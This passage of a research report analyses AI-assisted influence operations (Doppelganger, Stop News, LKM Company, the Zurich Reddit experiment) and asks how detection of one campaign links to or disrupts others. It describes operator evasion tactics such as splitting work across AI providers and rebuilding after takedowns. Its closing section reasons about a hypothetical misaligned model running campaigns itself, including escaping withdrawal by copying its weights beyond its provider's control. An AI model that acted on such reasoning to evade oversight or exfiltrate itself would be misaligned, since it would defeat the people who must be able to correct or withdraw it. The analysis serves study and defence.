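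The reports also described projects with no obvious connection to a research centre. The operators said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet had reported such an event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament had reacted to the news. Another report mentioned fake "leaked" recordings in Bolivia.

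Operators' reports of their own work can lead investigators to false links as well as true ones. According to CNA, the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, whether or not they were involved. OpenAI could not confirm all their claims. An investigator who believed every report would have attributed other people's activity to the operation and overestimated how many of its campaigns one discovery had exposed.

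### Several clients on one model

In 2025, Anthropic exposed a commercial service with over 100 personas. It is the closest known case to one model running separate campaigns. Its operator kept a separate set of political narratives for each client. According to The Hacker News (2025), the accounts supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests.

The personas wrote in different languages about different subjects, so a detector that matches posts by meaning would probably not have found the accounts working on European politics, and neither would a Kenyan reader who recognised a bot. Anthropic, however, could see the operator's use of Claude for different clients together. It uses software to summarise large numbers of conversations with Claude and flag harmful requests. If the provider discovers a campaign in a case like this, the linkage probability is close to 1.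 Nobody knows what it would have been if a reader or a platform had found one of the campaigns first.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger service that left more public evidence. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. One Claude account produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for roughly 70 sham news websites, each with a matching X account. Over 250 more X accounts posted comments to promote them. The service sometimes rewrote one news story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

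The websites were all registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and their shared hosting allowed Anthropic to connect them to one operator. Most of the fake commenters joined X in June and July of the same year. On 11 September, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Despite the opposite political slants, an outsider could in principle have noticed the registration dates, the shared hosting and the timing without access to Claude's records.

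Anthropic could not confirm who had paid for which articles, so the number of separate attempts is unknown. A client with an interest in the DRC may have paid for the 318 articles on that country, and much of the rest may have been there to make the sites look like real newspapers. Most of the content got little response from real people, which would be expected whether the campaigns shared a fatal flaw or each had a small independent chance of success. Anthropic also shut down the service's account before the service had built an audience.

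A provider may be able to link campaigns run from separate accounts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a political party. His software always requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, a pattern that is easy to recognise. Users at three Iranian state institutions hid their location with virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their employers to Claude.

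### The operations compared

Investigators do not always publish what first caught their attention, so the second column gives the earliest lead they have reported.

| Operation | Earliest reported lead | What linked the accounts | What it led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox8 (2023) | Refusals posted by mistake | The same three websites | 1,140 accounts |
| Clemson's X network (2024) | Not reported | Reply-only behaviour, leaked prompts | At least 686 accounts, nine political targets |
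| Meliorator (2024) | Not reported | Two email domains | 968 accounts and a Russian bot farm |
| OrdinAIry People (found 2024) | Not reported | Profile images and changes, phrasing, prompts | Over 500 accounts |
| PromptPasta (2025) | Similar account details and behaviour | Creation dates, pictures, working hours | At least 400 accounts |
| Anthropic's commercial service (2025) | Use of Claude | One operator's use of Claude | Over 100 personas, several clients |
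| Fish Food (2026) | Use of ChatGPT | Exact matches with generated batches | X and Telegram accounts, plans for Africa |
| Burke Institute (2026) | AI-generated posts | Posts, logos and summaries from ChatGPT | A front organisation, a dozen Telegram channels |
| LKM Company (2026) | Use of Claude | Shared hosting, registration dates, timing | About 70 websites, over 300 X accounts |
| Bogus Bylines (2026) | Use of ChatGPT | Editing and pitches done in ChatGPT | Seven personas, almost 100 articles |
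| Dark Clark (2026) | Use of ChatGPT | Internal reports | A research centre and several other projects |

None of these investigators relied on a statistical fingerprint to connect accounts. When the model's text helped, it was usually because an operator had posted something by mistake or a provider had the original. Most of the other links came from how the operators worked, such as opening accounts in batches, using one host for every website or writing up their achievements for a manager. In another of OpenAI's investigations, which concerned a court case in Argentina, a ChatGPT user pasted in the operation's rule that each fake account should post 20 times a day.

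This does not show that fingerprints fail in practice. A provider with an exact copy of a post does not need one, and outside investigators who already have creation dates and shared websites may not look for one. The 686 accounts had posted about 190 times each on average, which might have been enough text for the kind of attribution test that works in experiments, but nobody has reported trying one on them.

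### The operations that nobody caught

All this evidence comes from detected operations, and careless operations are easier to detect. Suppose that half of 200 operations are careless, and that investigators catch 50% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. The case reports would then cover 50 careless operations and five careful ones. A reader who generalized from them would conclude that about nine in ten operations are careless, when the true share is half.

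Companies also select which investigations to publish. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical. Alethea and Graphika sell the kind of monitoring that their reports demonstrate, which gives them a reason to publish the investigations that went well.

Investigators can estimate how many operations go undetected by comparing two lists of those that were caught. Suppose one investigator finds 60 operations, another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The first has found half of the second's operations. If the second list is a fair sample of all operations, the first has also found half of the total, so the total is about 120. But Meta and OpenAI give each other leads, which puts more operations on both lists. With 30 in common instead of 20, the estimate falls to 80. The estimate also leaves out operations that neither company could detect.

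Providers see only what people do with their own models. The Chinese operation also ran DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers, and the No Bell operator used Gemini as well as ChatGPT. Claude does not generate images, so the Bangladeshi operator probably took his image prompts to another company. Once material leaves Claude, Anthropic has to rely on public research and other companies to find out what happened to it. The output of the X network that Clemson studied rose sharply in June 2024, the month the network switched from an OpenAI model to Dolphin. A presidential debate that month may explain the timing, but if OpenAI had been watching the network, it would have lost track of it just as the network became most active.

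The bias also affects estimates of the linkage probability, ℓ, because case reports record only the links that investigators found. If an operator runs ten campaigns and a platform discovers one, the published report will describe an operator with one campaign. The share of reports that mention several campaigns is therefore not an estimate of ℓ. Estimating ℓ would require a complete list of an operator's campaigns, including those that nobody exposed. Internal reports are the closest thing to such a list, but whoever wrote Dark Clark's reports had reasons to exaggerate.

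The evidence is even less informative about a misaligned model running campaigns for itself. Many of the operators in these cases made mistakes that come with human organisations, such as keeping office hours, reporting to superiors and using a chatbot whose foreign provider could monitor them. A model acting alone might do none of this, but it would still need email addresses, hosting and accounts with creation dates. Copies of one model often answer an open question in the same way, so copies that set up campaigns separately might well choose the same services and routines.

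## What happened to the other campaigns after one was exposed

Investigators who connect several campaigns to one operator can report them all at once, but the campaigns may continue. In the race between success and exposure, an exposed campaign counted as over. If the operator can replace its losses within a day, even a high probability of linkage does it little harm.

### Back within a day

Doppelganger is a Russian operation that publishes fake articles, many of them on imitations of well-known news sites, and spreads them through social media. EU DisinfoLab first exposed it in September 2022. Two years later, the US Justice Department announced the seizure of 32 internet domains used in the operation in *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*.

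A month after the seizure, DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) counted twelve replacement sites, most of which had appeared within 24 hours. The operators kept the old names but used new endings such as .cc or .so, and registered some of the sites seconds apart. They moved the old articles across and published new ones at about the same pace as before.

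The replacements were easy to connect with the seized sites. DFRLab found the same Google Analytics account numbers on both, similar usernames, and links to images still stored on the old domains. The sites were therefore nearly certain to be found together, but the operators still replaced some of them. The 12 replacements for 32 domains can't be treated as a survival rate, because DFRLab may have missed some replacements and the operators may not have wanted every site back.

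Sanctions did not end the operation either. The European Union sanctioned the Social Design Agency, the company behind Doppelganger, in July 2023. Nazari and Frühwirth, in *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions*, counted 959 Doppelganger tweets between 3 November and 4 December 2024. They had already told X how to recognise the accounts, whose identifying behaviour had not changed. The tweets linked to many domains, which shared only a few IP addresses.

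The accounts on X survived because X took no visible action, not because they were hard to find. Nazari and Frühwirth say that Meta was much better at acting on the same operation. How many campaigns survive an exposure therefore depends partly on whether anyone who can remove them does so, a factor unrelated to the model that writes the text.

Later reports show that the operation continued. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) observed it on X in data that ran to February 2025. DomainTools' *The SDA / Structura / Doppelgänger, Influence Operations, Infrastructure, Reach, and Potential* (2026) describes social media accounts the operators expect to lose and domains they replace quickly. It also examines one fake outlet's staff list, a full newsroom of invented editors, analysts and reporters. The operators can move these personas to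 a new site when they lose the old one.

How much an exposure disrupts an operator depends on how quickly the operator can replace the lost campaigns. Suppose exposures take down all of an operator's campaigns together, on average after 100 days of activity. If the campaigns are back the next day, they run 99% of the time. If the operator needs another 100 days to rebuild an audience, they run only half the time. Operators can replace domains quickly, but rebuilding followers and a reputation usually takes longer.

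Doppelganger may have had little of either to lose. DFRLab found no evidence that people widely shared the twelve sites' articles on traditional social media. X counted over 4.1 million views of the 959 tweets, but Nazari and Frühwirth don't trust that count because the agency may use bots to inflate it and meet its targets. An operation can survive for years without persuading many people, so its persistence is evidence about exposure, not about p.

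Exposing one campaign might even help others avoid detection. DFRLab suggests that Doppelganger attracts the attention of researchers, journalists and governments while the Kremlin probably tries more covert methods elsewhere. If so, a conspicuous campaign makes investigators less likely to find the covert ones, which is the opposite of linkage. This would be hard to confirm because the evidence would have to come from campaigns that nobody noticed.

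A message can also keep circulating after its original outlet is sanctioned or shut down. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that material from sanctioned Russian media is still easy to reach in the EU, partly because the Pravda network, a separate group of websites, republishes it. Schroeder and colleagues think the network publishes mainly so that web crawlers will collect its articles as training text for language models, since its sites have few human visitors and repeat the same articles across hundreds of domains. Taking down such a site does not remove the copies that crawlers have already made.

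### Stop News changed its habits

The Stop News case is a better test for campaigns that rely on a model, because the model's provider acted against the operator twice. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts in Russia that wrote for websites posing as news outlets in Africa and the UK. OpenAI started its investigation from details Meta had published and then banned the accounts. The activity looked like the work of a marketing company, which also used ChatGPT to promote businesses around St Petersburg.

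A year later, OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), a follow-up with the same title, reported that the operation had returned to ChatGPT and that OpenAI had banned it again. The operators still used the same fake outlets but rarely asked for images, whereas in 2024 they had used an unusual number of AI-generated ones, often bright cartoons. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, also saw a drastic fall in AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI published their reports.

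They now used ChatGPT mainly for text, including scripts for short videos. In the most elaborate cases, they wrote a script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces, and asked ChatGPT for a video prompt for each. They then apparently gave the prompts to another company's model, though OpenAI could not confirm which one.

The operation made at least two attempts, by the definition used here. Its French articles attacked France and the United States and praised Russia's role in Africa, while its English articles criticised Ukraine and the countries supporting it. OpenAI found both attempts in 2024 and banned the accounts behind them, but both were active again in 2025, so the shared exposure interrupted them without ending them.

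The operators' new methods could make a third discovery harder. A detector trained on the 2024 cartoons would miss most of the 2025 material, and an operator who divides the work among several companies leaves each with only part of the record. Neither report establishes that the operators changed their methods to hide. They may instead have wanted to reach people who watch short videos.

Accounts differ somewhat on when the operation was active. Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts* reports that, according to VIGINUM, the websites seemed to have been inactive since December. OpenAI shows videos from January and June 2025 featuring an AI-generated newsreader on a TikTok channel without the Stop News brand. Both accounts could be right if the operators had shifted from the websites to video. In that case, someone who checked only the known sites would have wrongly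 concluded that exposure had ended the operation.

Stop News attracted few people before or after the first ban. In August 2025 its main X account for Africa had 172 followers, and no post had more than four retweets. The TikTok and YouTube channels had about 1,900 followers each, and one of their videos reached 63,300 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that the videos had spread further.

OpenAI also withdrew its earlier evidence of a wider impact. In 2024 the UK-focused sites seemed to have formed partnerships with a school in Wales and a church in Yorkshire. VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had used technical flaws to add text to the organisations' websites. Hardly anyone noticed the two campaigns, so they can't show whether exposure damages a campaign that is working.

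### Thirty-four accounts on Reddit

In an experiment from November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. Users who change their minds award the commenter a "delta", and the researchers' accounts did persuade people, at least by that measure.

The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that 17% of ordinary AI comments earned a delta, as did 18% of personalised ones and 9% of those from a model trained on earlier winning comments, compared with 3% of human comments. The results cover the 478 AI comments that remained after the researchers discarded those on posts that users later deleted. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, criticise the study for not controlling for bots and deleted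 posts, among other things.

*Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports the researchers' own figures on detection. They said they had tried to launch 34 accounts and that Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them within the first two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. The other 13 kept posting, and the researchers put their output at 10 to 15 comments a day. This must be the total for all 13, since the moderators counted about 1,700 comments over roughly four months. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (AI Incident Database, 2025), also names 13 accounts that were still active.

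Reddit caught 62% of the accounts without discovering the experiment. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, as saying that the company did not know about the experiment beforehand. According to the draft, no user of the forum raised a concern that AI had written the comments.

The 21 bans were probably not independent, which weakens the evidence for a low linkage probability. If they had been independent, and each had a 20% chance of leading Reddit to the remaining accounts, those accounts would have had less than a 1% chance of escaping. But Reddit may have caught all 21 with one filter for suspicious new accounts, in which case the bans count as only one failure to find the rest. The 34 accounts were also personas on one forum, not separate campaigns.

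Some accounts lasted four months, which almost certainly would not have happened if accounts had kept disappearing at the rate of the first two weeks. The constant exposure rate in the race is therefore wrong for this case. Reddit seems to have been much better at catching new accounts than established ones, even though a longer history gives a detector more text to work with. An operator might exploit this by opening many accounts and building its campaigns on those that survive.

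Detecting 21 of the accounts had not led to the other 13, which were exposed only when the researchers disclosed the study. In March 2025, they told the moderators about it and gave them a list of the accounts. The 13 were still active when the moderators informed the forum in late April. Within days, all the listed accounts had been suspended, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), and Lee confirmed that Reddit had banned every account involved.

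By then the comments had already changed some users' minds, and banning the accounts did not reverse that. At the rates in the draft, the 478 comments would have earned between 43 and 86 deltas. The case doesn't isolate the effect of a single model, because most replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, another model chose the best of 16 drafts, and a researcher checked each comment before it was posted.

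### What exposure does to an audience

Whether exposure undoes a campaign's effect depends on why people believed it. An argument can still persuade people who know a machine wrote it. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) describes two large studies, published in *Science* and *Nature*, in which chatbots changed people's views of candidates and policies. Participants in the *Nature* study knew they were talking to an AI. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) raises the possibility that people will find an argument more credible from an AI than from a person they would have ignored.

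But nobody had lied to those participants about who was speaking. One Zurich account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and argued from that experience, so little of its argument is left once readers learn the experience was invented. A comment that cites figures on teachers' pay loses less of its force, because readers can still check the figures. Campaigns that rely on personal stories are therefore probably more vulnerable to exposure than campaigns that rely on facts, although both may lose readers who resent the deception.

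An experiment could test whether exposing a persona changes its readers' opinions by letting people read its posts, telling half of them that it was fake, and measuring both groups' opinions before and after. Researchers could then show both groups posts by unconnected accounts to see whether the distrust spreads. Studies that label a message as AI-written from the start can't answer either question, because participants have no chance to believe the source before they see the label.

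The reaction to the Zurich experiment gives some reason to expect distrust to spread. Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell University research lab on online communities, asked whether forum members would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article wrote that they would become impossible to persuade if AI comments became common. Such remarks are weak evidence because people are not very good at predicting their own behaviour.

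Widespread distrust would be a shared cause of failure, but a milder one than a ban. If it halved every campaign's chance of success from 1% to 0.5%, a hundred otherwise independent campaigns would still have a 39% chance of at least one success, compared with 63% before. The distrust would also affect other operators' campaigns and honest strangers.

Schroeder and colleagues think some operators might welcome exposure because that damage may be their aim. They point out that the Internet Research Agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, so its failure to change votes does not mean it failed completely. Once people know fake accounts are common, they may also mistake real users for bots, and an operator can encourage this by accusing its opponents of being fake.

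If this argument is right, exposing one campaign can help another. An operator might run some campaigns to promote a candidate and others to convince people that nothing online is genuine. A scandal that ruined the first group would support the message of the second, so the two groups' outcomes would be negatively correlated.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and describe reactions that could limit them. Some people may turn to professional journalism or to smaller communities where they know the members. A scandal can also confuse only the people who hear about it. Stop News had so few followers that its exposure may well have reached more people than its posts. But a short news story about a failed operation could just as easily reassure readers as alarm them.

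### What a single response can stop

The consequences of an exposure also depend on where the model runs and who directs it. When a human operator uses a hosted model, the provider can ban every account it connects to that person, which interrupts even campaigns with no visible link to one another. The operator still has their staff, personas and websites, and can use other companies' models. The provider could stop every campaign by withdrawing the model, but this would also cut off all its honest users, so a company seems unlikely to do that because of one customer like Stop News.

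An operator who has downloaded a model can keep using it after another campaign is exposed, because the developer can't recall the copy. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, describes CopyCop, a pro-Russian network with over 300 fake news websites. CopyCop runs versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own computers. Recorded Future (2025) found that it probably uses two versions of the smallest Llama 3 model, both altered to remove restrictions.

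Governments and platforms can still remove the domains and accounts of an operator who runs the model locally. CopyCop prepares for this by keeping mirror copies of its sites at other addresses, according to Recorded Future. Campaigns that run the same model locally can also still fail together, because they share its weights.

No one has yet observed a misaligned model running influence campaigns for its own ends, so we can only reason about what would happen if one were exposed. If the model ran on its provider's computers and the provider discovered one of its campaigns, the provider would have no customer to ban, because the model itself would be the operator. Every copy of the model has the same weights and may have the same aims. The natural response would be to withdraw or retrain the model, and either could end all its campaigns at once.

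| Arrangement | What one response can stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Human operator, hosted model | All the operator's use of that model | Staff, personas, websites, other companies' models |
| Human operator, downloaded model | The domains and accounts that someone takes down | The model and everything needed to start again |
| Misaligned model on its provider's computers (reasoning only) | Every campaign, if the provider withdraws the model | Any copies outside the provider's control |

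The people who ran Doppelganger were still at work the day after its domains were seized, and they could register new ones. A model could not carry on like this after its provider withdrew it, unless it had already copied its weights to a computer the provider doesn't control. It would then be in much the same position as an operator with a downloaded model.

Withdrawal is far from certain, however. Investigators would have to trace the exposed campaign to the model, recognise that no person was directing it, and convince the provider to act. The second step may be the hardest, since every known case has had a human operator and investigators would look for one again. If the probabilities of these steps were 50%, 20% and 30%, the linkage probability would be 3%. With a 1% chance that a lone campaign succeeds before exposure, the model's overall chance of success could not exceed about 25%,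 however many campaigns it ran.

These probabilities are invented, and they would not stay constant. After one confirmed case, investigators would consider the same explanation much sooner, and the provider could search its records for similar activity by other copies. But the provider might hesitate to withdraw a widely used model, because doing so is expensive and the evidence about the model's aims might be ambiguous. It might instead restrict what the model can do while it investigates, which would leave some campaigns running for a time.
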